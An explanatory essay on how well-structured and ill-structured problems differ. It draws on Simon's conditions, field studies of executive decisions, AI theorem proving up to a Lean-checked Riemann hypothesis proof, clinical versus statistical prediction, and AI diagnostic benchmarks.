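Simon first applied the conditions to finding proofs of theorems in formal logic, which looked like an extreme case of structure. A mechanical proof checker meets the first condition, and the fifth is no obstacle because a proof does not act on the world. The fourth is harder to meet, because someone who is stuck may reason about the logic from outside or borrow an idea from the proof of a similar theorem. Requiring all such resources to be listed in advance excludes many of the best methods, but without that requirement the problem is open-ended. The theorem provers of 1973 usually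 failed on difficult theorems because there was too much to search. People said that the programs lacked ingenuity, and Simon replied that ingenuity generally means stepping outside the original problem space.

Simon concluded that choosing one chess move is a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is an ill-structured one. Every position has a best move in principle, but no computer can follow every line of play to the end. A program instead picks the move that scores highest on an evaluation function, an approximate formula for how good a position is, and that move can still lose. The opponent's reply then adds information from outside the program, which has to start again from a position it may not have predicted.

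Designing a house meets almost none of the conditions for a well-structured problem. The client supplies a family size and a budget, and according to Simon, the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Neither of them has a test for a successful house. Nobody could list all the structures and materials that might be considered, though Simon's own attempt includes camel hide and ice. Drawings and models only partly predict how the finished building will turn out. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

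In Simon's account, architects cope with designing a house by working on one small, well-structured problem at a time. The idea of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind utilities, and these include a heating system. An engineer can then use a handbook to work out how to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside and the walls lose heat at a known rate. The solver works on each problem until memory, a drawing or a specialist supplies a new requirement that changes it.

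When an architect works this way, a later decision can spoil an earlier one without the architect noticing, and some requirements never come to mind. As with the siblings' votes, the order of the steps also affects the result, even though that order may be arbitrary. An architect who starts with the facade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

Simon thought it "not exaggerating much" to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised for a solver. He granted that much of the effort of problem solving goes into this preparation, but he and his colleague Allen Newell rejected the objection that it must then be all the real work. If it were, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, yet people who have long known the rules of chess still find each game hard.

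Simon supported his account of design with a study of what a composer said aloud while writing a fugue and an official's 1923 description of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments settled the ship's final details, each with a fairly clear task. Such cases show that people can break an open problem into clear parts, but not how often this works or whether dividing the work differently would have produced a better ship. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) reviews more than forty years of later research on puzzles, classroom exercises and design. It supports Simon's claim that the same principles of information processing apply to all three, and adds that the principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

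Simon's conditions differ in kind. A faster computer or a better-informed solver may come to meet the second, third, fourth and sixth. The first also requires the people concerned to agree on what they are trying to achieve, which no computer can supply. In the house example the architect largely decides, and Simon remarks that the more distinguished the architect, the less the client should expect to have a say. That may do no harm when one client has freely hired one architect. But if the three siblings asked a consultant to formalise the question of their father's care, whoever wrote down the criterion would settle their disagreement for them.

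### Structure relative to a decision maker

Moore and Chang drew a stronger conclusion in 1980. According to Ginzberg and Stohr, they held that calling a problem structured or unstructured has meaning only in relation to a particular decision maker or group. They therefore left structure out of their definition of a decision support system and instead described such systems as ones that people use at irregular intervals for future-oriented data analysis and modelling. Ginzberg and Stohr objected that this would exclude a system that managers consult every Monday about current operations. They also thought that the new definitions of the time neglected the purpose of these systems, which was to support decisions.

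Whether a problem is structured can depend on what the decision maker knows or on what they want, and the two cases call for different remedies. A shopkeeper who has never heard of the stock-ordering formula has no procedure for deciding how much to order, but a colleague who knows the formula could teach it in ten minutes. A renter who cares only about the rent has a structured problem, while another renter looking at the same flats is torn between rent and journey time. The first renter has no information that would resolve the second's conflict.

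When the three siblings voted on their father's home, the same question was structured for each sibling but unstructured for the group.

The classes are still not arbitrary. Once it is clear whose decision it is, whether that person or group has an agreed criterion and a workable procedure is a question of fact. But a company's list of "structured decisions" is incomplete unless it also names the people whose criterion counts. For example, a bank may consider its formula for granting loans settled while its applicants dispute it.

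To measure how much structure depends on the problem and how much on the person, researchers would have to give each of several decision makers the same set of different problems. The best-known field studies did not do this.

### Field studies of strategic decisions

Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976), in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, studied 25 decision processes in organisations. They counted a process as unstructured if the organisation had not met it in quite the same form before and had no ready set of responses, which is close to Simon's idea of a nonprogrammed decision. In their opening paragraph (reproduced by the blog Value Investing World, 2007), they complain that researchers had concentrated on routine operating decisions because these are easier to describe and quantify. As a result, management science had strongly influenced the lower and middle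 levels of organisations but had almost no influence at the top, where they thought people most needed better methods.

They found a common pattern in the 25 cases. Nickols (2015), in *Strategic Decision Making*, sets out their model, which has three phases and seven routines:

- In identification, people recognise that something calls for a decision and diagnose what it is.
- In development, they search for ready-made solutions or design their own.
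- In selection, they screen out unsuitable options, evaluate the rest and choose, and get the choice authorised.

These phases resemble Simon's intelligence, design and choice. People may evaluate options by analysis, judgement or bargaining. In the model, an interruption can also send the process back to an earlier phase, for example when a new option turns up late. A firm about to sign for new offices might return to the search because the building next door has come on the market.

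The title puts "unstructured" in quotation marks because the authors thought that a structure underlies such processes. They found this structure in the steps people take, which does not make the problems themselves structured. Two boards could go through the same seven routines with the same facts and buy different companies. The model includes bargaining, which suggests that the people involved did not always agree on what they wanted.

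*The Conduct of Decision Making* (Nutt, 1986) covered more decisions. For each one, Nutt interviewed two executives who had been closely involved, asked them to describe what happened in order, and met both again if their accounts differed. He kept a case only if the two agreed on the sequence and gave enough detail. The work took seven years, at about twenty hours per case, and produced one kind of profile for 84 decisions and another for 73. He sorted the cases into types, sorted them again a year later without looking at his first attempt, and had other researchers sort them too. The results agreed closely.

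| Process | Where the solution comes from | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Historical model | Practice that an executive has seen elsewhere | 41% |
| Off-the-shelf | Proposals from vendors or consultants | 30% |
| Nova | A new idea developed for the purpose | 15% |
| Appraisal | An existing idea whose value is unknown or disputed | 7% |
| Search | Whatever workable idea trusted colleagues turn up | 7% |

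In 83% of the decisions Nutt studied, executives settled the main features of a solution early and spent the rest of the process refining, testing or defending it. In about a fifth of all cases, they largely copied a single organisation or unit they admired. Textbooks advise managers to define the problem, set goals, generate alternatives and then choose, but Nutt found "nothing remotely resembling" this sequence in any case.

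Nutt's explanation is that many executives could not tolerate uncertainty and created an artificial certainty in its place. A request for proposals, for example, quickly produces something tangible, but the executive has to state exactly what the organisation needs when this is often unclear. Vendors then have a well-defined problem, because each proposal can be tested against the specification. The specification itself may be wrong, however, and Nutt writes that no test can show whether an executive has picked the correct problem. A firm trying to balance what it owes against what customers owe it will consider quite different options from one asking how to earn more.

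Nutt's findings support Simon, since they show people turning open problems into closed ones before solving them. But the way they do it is less flattering than in Simon's account. Simon's architect adds requirements as they come to mind and revises the design, while many of Nutt's executives dropped most of the possible solutions at the start. An observer who arrived late would see a structured problem in both cases, so an orderly decision process is poor evidence that the people involved ever agreed on a criterion.

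People interviewed after a decision remember it as more orderly than it was, and Nutt's rule of keeping only cases on which two executives agreed may have removed the messiest ones. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) questioned the assumption that an organisation's decisions are identifiable events that researchers can isolate. For example, a firm may drift out of a market over five years without anyone deciding to leave. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Handbook of Decision Making*, concede that the term "strategic" has become more confusing than enlightening. Researchers who look for large, expensive decisions select by importance, but an important decision, such as where to put a factory, can be highly structured.

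The field studies therefore show what executives reported doing when a decision had no standard procedure, but they cannot separate the effect of the problem from the effect of the solver, because different executives in different organisations made each decision. If a hospital copied a neighbouring hospital's billing system, the reason could be that billing systems are hard to assess, that the hospital's director dislikes uncertainty, or both.

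### A laboratory test with students

Laboratory experiments allow more control. Peeter Kirs, Lawrence Sanders, Robert Cerveny and Daniel Robey ran one with MBA students and published it in 1989 as *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*. Critics had complained that even widely accepted frameworks in the field lacked empirical support and measurable definitions of their terms.

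The students' answers depended partly on their field dependency and partly on how the experimenters presented the material. Simon, or Moore and Chang, would expect both effects, because field dependency is a trait of the solver and presentation is part of preparing the problem.

An experiment of this kind can show that a difference between people affects what they perceive. But the students did not have to solve a problem, agree on a criterion or face the consequences, and MBA students working alone could not represent a divided board.

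### Stock orders and workshop schedules since 1971

Some problems have stayed the same while their solvers changed, which allows a different kind of test. Gorry and Scott Morton predicted in 1971 that the line between structured and unstructured decisions would keep moving as people understood more decisions well enough to hand them to a computer. They didn't expect managers to run out of work, since "for every one we solve there are ten to turn our attention to". They also expected building systems for unstructured decisions to speed up this shift, because it makes analysts study how people decide.

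Their own example was reordering stock. In 1913, the engineer Ford Harris published a formula for the order size that gives the lowest yearly cost. A criterion and a method therefore existed decades before firms had computers, but well-paid managers went on placing orders by skill. Firms probably lacked a cheap way to track demand and costs for thousands of items. Under the newer definition, the problem was always structured, and only the way firms handled it changed.

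Even in inventory control, part of the decision remained unstructured. Gorry and Scott Morton claimed success for standard items, where running out means losing a sale. A hospital that stocks a snakebite antidote has to decide how much risk of running out it will accept, and the formula does not supply that figure.

Workshop scheduling is a harder test because they had put it on the unstructured side. But elsewhere in the same article they credited system designers with "very good decisions" in production scheduling, so the division was already unclear. By 1977 Hax and Meal had a planning and scheduling system that combined optimisation with rules of thumb. Ginzberg and Stohr cite this system as an example of decision support.

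The textbook version of job-shop scheduling had a clear criterion for judging schedules long before there was a method for finding the best one. In 1963 Fisher and Thompson published a test case with ten jobs and ten machines, in which the aim is to finish everything as early as possible. Anyone could check a proposed schedule in minutes, but nobody could prove which schedule was best until 1989, when Jacques Carlier and Éric Pinson showed that none finishes in fewer than 930 units of time. Ordinary software now solves this case in seconds, although the problem is NP-hard and the software can still fail on larger cases.

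Scheduling in a real workshop has moved less far towards being a structured problem. The manager may care about late orders, overtime and one customer who must not be disappointed, and has to weigh these against each other before anyone can optimise the schedule. Machines also break down, which violates Simon's fifth condition. A program can make a new schedule within seconds of a breakdown, but only for the aims that someone has given it.

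### Theorem proving up to the Riemann hypothesis

Simon's own test cases, including chess, also moved along the scale from unstructured to structured. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs have long been stronger than any person. Nobody knows the best opening move yet, but programs surpassed people without finding provably best moves because the result of each game provided a definite test of whether one program was better than another.

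Theorem proving took longer and then changed fast. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that these were hard puzzles with known answers, which left it unclear whether such models could help with open questions. By August 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten open problems. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, according to a quote in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

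Two months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, and each result took about three hours of computing on average. In the first days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and fourteen others needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

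On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes the announcement and explains why it mattered that Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean. Lean checks a proof step by step, which is a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

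The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and other people confirmed it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement.
4. Several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

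Michael Rubinstein ran his own tests on university computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second checking program found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

Machines can carry out the last three checks. People must do the first, because no program can check whether a formal sentence captures what Riemann meant. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement beforehand. This is what Simon meant by preparing a problem for a solver, and it can take real work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. Some of them were ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of the problems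 went from open to solved, although for some, someone had only found or confirmed an older solution.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The post calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to such problems.

The field studies lacked a comparison in which the problem stayed fixed while the solver changed. Alpöge and Claude provided one when they answered a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years. The criterion for an answer had not changed, so the difference was a more capable solver. Simon had predicted something close to this. He wrote that the programs of his day lacked a very large memory of knowledge that they could draw on as a problem developed, and that with one they should be able to handle ill-structured problems. Language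 models have such a memory. He also expected that progress would need no new kind of mechanism, which is more doubtful, because these models learn their knowledge from text and practice, while programmers wrote the rules of the systems he described.

### Whether any problem moved without a checkable criterion

Stock orders, workshop schedules, chess and theorem proving all had a definite test of success before they were computerised. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can announce that a problem is solved only if they can tell that it is. A problem without such a test could hardly have made this list. Gorry and Scott Morton suggest another reason why structured problems are computerised first. These problems tend to be much the same in many organisations, so they attract more people to work on them and their solutions are easier to reuse, whereas a merger looks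 unique to the firm considering it.

A clear criterion is not enough for a solver to succeed. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results for about 9% of them, although the others have an equally definite test for a correct proof. Mathematics also has an advantage that most decisions lack, because, as djbinder puts it, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". Success in theorem proving therefore cannot show how well an equally capable solver would do with a clear criterion in a changing world.

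The parts of mathematics that have no such test, such as deciding which results are worth having, have not moved in the same way. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) dismissed the complaint by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. Aaronson does want to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly because people who understood the new ideas could use them elsewhere.

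There is also no automatic check of whether people can understand a proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the tests establish the proof but do not explain it, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. A later draft may prove them, but mathematicians will still have to judge whether the guide makes the proof clear, and a guide that is clear to specialists may still confuse students.

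Everyday writing is perhaps the best candidate for a problem that became more structured without a checkable criterion. Language models draft letters and summaries that millions of people use, though no test can identify the best letter. Developers achieved this partly by having people compare pairs of answers and training a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Like the evaluation function in chess, that prediction gives the computer something definite to maximise, but the highest-scoring answer can still be wrong for the person who asked. Letter writing has become more structured by the older definition, because a procedure now exists, but not by the newer one, because several good letters are still possible and the choice between them depends on the writer's preferences.

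Rankings of mathematical problems by importance show the same split. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by significance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses a procedure that needs no mathematicians, in which language models compare problems two at a time and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking. Comparisons by OpenAI's models and Claude have a weight of 1.00, those by GLM 0.95 and those by DeepSeek 0.90. The site describes these weights as modelling choices and the ranking as "not an expert consensus". Anyone can rerun the calculation with other weights, but mathematicians who disagree with the order cannot use a proof checker to settle the matter.

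## Comparisons of statistical formulas with expert judgement

Many decisions can't be checked as right or wrong, but depend on forecasts that can be. Members of a parole board may disagree about how much risk the public should bear, but they can check a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend against the prisoner's convictions after release. Since the 1920s, researchers have used such forecasts to compare statistical formulas with experts.

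### How the comparisons work

In a typical study, an expert and a formula each predict an outcome for the same people, and researchers count how often each was right. The formula can be very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men on parole in Illinois, such as their type of offence and whether they had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five.

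Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they expected a man to stay out of trouble, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's count. When they expected a new crime, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count. The psychiatrists were also undecided about many of the men, whereas the count produced a prediction for everyone.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, excluded comparisons in which only the expert could decline to predict, because leaving out difficult cases can make an expert look more accurate. They also required that both sides have the same information, or that one side have all of the other's and more. In most of the studies they reviewed, the expert had more information, and the formula never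 did. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, personality scores and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

A fair test also needs cases that were not used to set the formula's weights. Weights chosen to fit one group of people will partly fit chance features of that group, so the formula will look more accurate for them than for anyone else.

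### Results since 1954

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with expert judgement. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all but one, and a later check of that study's statistics showed a tie.

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted formulas or experts as clearly more accurate if their advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies and experts in 8, while the two were about equal in the other 64. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Other ways of analysing the same studies put formulas clearly ahead in as few as 33% of them and experts in as many as 16%. Grove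 and his colleagues had hoped to find fields in which experts excel, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. More training and experience did little to narrow the gap between experts and formulas.

Later reviews found similar results. Recht summarises a 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in which formulas did better in 52% of 48 comparisons, experts did better in 10%, and the rest were similar. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, examined 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 if predictions are unrelated to the outcome and 1 if they match it perfectly. For job performance, the average correlation was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, many of whom knew the job and the organisation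 well. For university grades, it was 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. There was almost no gap for other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, though that result is based on few students.

The evidence on crime is newer but rests on weaker studies. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021) examined nine earlier reviews and found that about two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and that serious flaws in method were common. In 2025 Viljoen and Goossens published a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgements. Risk assessment tools predicted reoffending better than unaided judgement, even after allowing for study quality.

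Ties between formulas and experts are still common. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) compared therapists' and a statistical model's predictions of which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right for 67% of patients and the therapists for 63%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count in favour of formulas because they usually cost less to use. That is reasonable for a counselling service that would otherwise pay someone to make the forecast, but the saving matters less when a therapist has to see the patient anyway.

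### Why crude weights do well

A formula with equal weights can also beat experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compares two applicants to a graduate programme. One has an entrance test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would give 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades would hardly count. An analyst therefore first converts each number to a standard score, which is its distance from the average divided by the typical spread. If test scores average 650 with a spread of 100, and grades average 3.5 with a spread of 0.25, the first applicant's standard scores are 1.0 and −0.8, which add up to 0.2, and the second applicant's are 0.3 and 0.8, which add up to 1.1.

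| Applicant | Test | Grades | Equal weights | Test counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The second applicant ranks higher either way, and the order changes only if the test counts more than about 2.3 times as much as grades. This is typical. If two standardised measures are unrelated to each other and the ideal formula counts one of them double, the equal-weight total still has a correlation of

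(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.95

with the ideal total. An ideal formula that correlates 0.50 with later success would therefore lose very little, because equal weights would still reach about 0.47. If the two measures are positively related, as test scores and grades usually are, the loss is smaller still. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum". Stock orders behave similarly, since ordering somewhat more or less than the best quantity adds little to the cost.

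Equal weights can even predict outcomes better than weights estimated from data, because weights estimated from few cases are inaccurate. Dawes says that estimating them well takes 15 or 20 cases per measure. The table shows correlations with the outcome in three of his examples. Analysts estimated the weights on one set of people and tested them on another.

| Forecast | People | Measures | Human judges | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
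|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Estimated weights clearly outperformed equal weights only where there were nearly 80 patients per measure. Equal weights beat the average human judge in all three cases. The comparison for professors' ratings is limited because the admissions committee's figure of 0.19 covers only 23 of the 111 students. The comparison for first-year grades is also limited, because the judges were graduate students rather than admissions staff.

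Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did worse than carefully weighted formulas. This fits with Dawes's finding that crude weights can work well on standardized scores, because raw scores can give one measure far too much influence. Crude weights also work only if someone has chosen relevant measures and knows whether a high value of each is good or bad.

### Inconsistency in expert judgement

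A formula always gives the same answer for the same data, but people often judge the same case differently at different times. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that experienced radiologists contradicted themselves about 20% of the time when they saw the same chest X-ray on two occasions.

Such variation reduces accuracy even when an expert is right on average. Suppose that 30% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend. A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a new crime, 0 for none) and square it, so lower scores are better. The average score for a forecast p is

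0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)².

A table that gives every such prisoner a 30% risk scores 0.21. An expert who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, for reasons unrelated to what they will do, scores 0.25.

If inconsistency causes much of experts' error, a formula that imitates an expert's habits should beat the expert. Researchers have tested this by estimating the average weight an expert gives each fact and applying those weights to every case. Dawes reports that such formulas did better than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. In one apparent exception, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of the time, compared with about 72% for the formulas that imitated them. When another researcher rescaled the financial figures, which were very unevenly spread, most of the formulas beat the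 officers. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities was more accurate than either, at 80%.

Consistency cannot fully explain why formulas outperform experts. Dawes and a colleague also tested formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each measure raised or lowered the prediction. On average these did about as well as formulas that imitated the judges, so the judges' sense of how much each fact matters seems to have added little. Their skill was in choosing and recording the facts. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated both individual features and overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' ratings of the features did.

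An expert may also depart from a formula for a good reason. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl argued that researchers can check such exceptions by recording each time an expert overrides the formula and counting how often the expert was right. Studies reviewed by Kuncel and colleagues find that experts' departures from a formula usually add little or no accuracy. Rare exceptions have little effect on an average, however, so these findings do not show that an expert who knows of an exception like the broken leg should ignore it.

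### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Some experts do have excellent intuition. Gary Klein studied firefighters who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman studied errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to explain why their research had left them with such different impressions of experts. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

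- The environment is regular enough that cues which people can observe are reliably connected with what happens next.
- People have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback on their judgements.

An environment can be regular even when it involves luck. In poker, for example, the odds are stable and a player soon sees the result of a hand. Firefighters and chess players also have regular environments and feedback they can learn from. Stock pickers and people who make long-term political forecasts do not, and Kahneman and Klein would not trust their intuition however confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein expected formulas to do best when cues are weak, because people miss such cues or use them inconsistently. They also thought formulas could outperform people in very regular environments, where people's attention sometimes lapses.

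Differences between medical specialties are consistent with the first condition. Sokol and colleagues put the rate of diagnostic error at 1% to 2% in visual specialties such as radiology and dermatology, and at around 15% in many others. They attribute the difference partly to how clearly the signs of disease stand out. These rates are compatible with Kahneman's figure for radiologists, since a specialty can have a low overall error rate even if its members judge some images inconsistently.

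Feedback can also be misleading. Dawes describes a waiter who decides that some customers will tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets a small tip. Admissions officers see how well the students they accepted do, but the course itself may have caused that success, and they rarely find out what became of the people they rejected. The therapists in the self-injury trial did not measurably improve as they treated more patients, and their predictions were no more accurate when they felt sure. Experience without good feedback may therefore increase people's confidence but not their accuracy.

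### Simple rules in unstable environments

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple rules often match or beat complex models, especially when data are scarce or conditions change. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most informative fact, moves to the next fact only if they tie, and ignores the rest once one option is better. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested it on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. They compared it with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every fact. On the cases used to fit the regression, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

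The new cases came from the same data sets, so that test shows an advantage when data are scarce but doesn't cover changing conditions. Google Flu Trends, which estimated doctor visits for flu from online searches, is a better example of those. It missed the early spread of swine flu in 2009, outside the usual season, and after engineers revised it, it predicted too many visits. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues showed in *Transparent Modeling of Influenza Incidence* (2022) that repeating the latest weekly figure gave a smaller average error than Google Flu Trends between 2007 and 2015.

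The earlier example of two unrelated measures also shows why a crude rule, such as equal weighting, can cope better with change. An analyst finds that the first measure matters twice as much as the second and weights it accordingly. Conditions then change so that the second matters twice as much as the first. The analyst's formula's correlation with the ideal formula falls from 1 to 0.80, while an equal-weight formula has a correlation of 0.95 both before and after the change.

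The advantage disappears if a measure changes direction. If the first measure still counts double but high values of the second become a bad sign, the old formula's correlation with the new ideal formula is 0.60, and the equal-weight formula's is about 0.32. Kuncel and colleagues write that nobody has observed such a reversal in hiring, where the qualities that make a good manager have stayed much the same for decades. In other fields, however, Recht writes that formulas can stop working. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because old ones lose accuracy, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they can become ineffective within years.

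If new cases are unlike any in the past, experts lack relevant experience just as formulas lack relevant data. Someone who notices a change can respond before new data arrive, but the best response may be to replace the formula rather than return to case-by-case judgement.

### Structured forecasts within semi-structured decisions

Every study in this literature needs a measurable outcome that researchers agree to use as the score. Recht adds that the possible outcomes must be few, the data must be machine-readable, and the score must be an average over many cases. Under these conditions, the best forecast for anyone is the rate at which the outcome occurs among people with the same data. A formula that estimates this rate well is hard to beat, which is why Recht calls the contest "rigged". The formula is still useful to anyone who wants forecasts that are accurate on average, but its better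 score does not show that the measured outcome was the right one to care about.

In the study of graduate admissions, the outcome to be predicted was a professor's rating a few years later. Dawes would have preferred to predict "professional self-actualization", but nobody had defined it precisely, and measuring it would have taken at least twenty years. The admissions committee may also have wanted students with unusual interests or from poor families. If so, the low correlation between its judgements and the ratings partly reflects a different aim, not only poor judgement.

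People who agree on a forecast may still need to make different decisions, because they may disagree about how bad each possible mistake is. Suppose a parole board regards one new crime by a released prisoner as four times as bad as keeping in prison someone who would not have reoffended. If the risk of a new crime is p, releasing the prisoner has an expected harm of 4p and refusing parole has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the board should release only prisoners with a risk below 20%. A board that considers the two mistakes equally bad should release anyone with a risk below 50%. If both boards accept a formula's estimate that a prisoner's risk is 30%, the first should refuse parole and the second should grant it.

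Finding the most accurate forecast is a structured problem once the score is fixed. Choosing a threshold remains semi-structured, because it depends on how the board weighs the two kinds of mistake. Diagnosis involves a similar trade-off. Simple diagnostic rules have rarely beaten doctors outright in the few studies that compare them, and a rule that clears more patients tends to miss more disease. Whether such a rule is an improvement depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary test or treatment.

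People can separate the two parts of such a decision in practice. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support its preferred bullet. Dawes describes how the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers which effects mattered. These were stopping an attacker, causing serious injury and endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated every bullet on each effect. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the effects, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The resulting bullet was better than the existing one on all three, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

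Dawes presents this as another success for equal weights, but the weights here express a value judgement. Researchers can test equal weights in a forecast against what happens, whereas no later event could show whether preventing an injury deserves the same weight as stopping an attacker. The new bullet was better than the old one on every count, so that comparison did not depend on the weights. But Denver had eight Pareto-efficient bullets to choose from, and other weights could have led to a different choice.

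## Experiments with AI advice and decision aids

The studies that compared formulas with experts tested them separately. In practice, a person often sees a computer's advice before deciding, so it also matters what people do with it. Researchers can measure this most easily when a case has a known answer. Choosing a marketing plan or a medical treatment may have several defensible answers, so researchers must define a good decision before they can test whether advice improves decisions.

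### Diagnosis when the answer is known

A diagnosis is usually a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a program that works towards a diagnosis step by step. It runs a simulated panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it updates its working diagnosis after each result. Most medical AI systems instead analyse a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once.

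Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe the benchmark that Microsoft built for such systems. It has three roles:

- The diagnostic agent, which is the system under test, receives a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.
- The gatekeeper holds the full case. It returns the real result of a test if the case includes one, and otherwise makes up a realistic result. If it returned nothing, the agent could guess that the patient's own doctors had not needed that test.
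- The judge compares the final diagnosis with the true one on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

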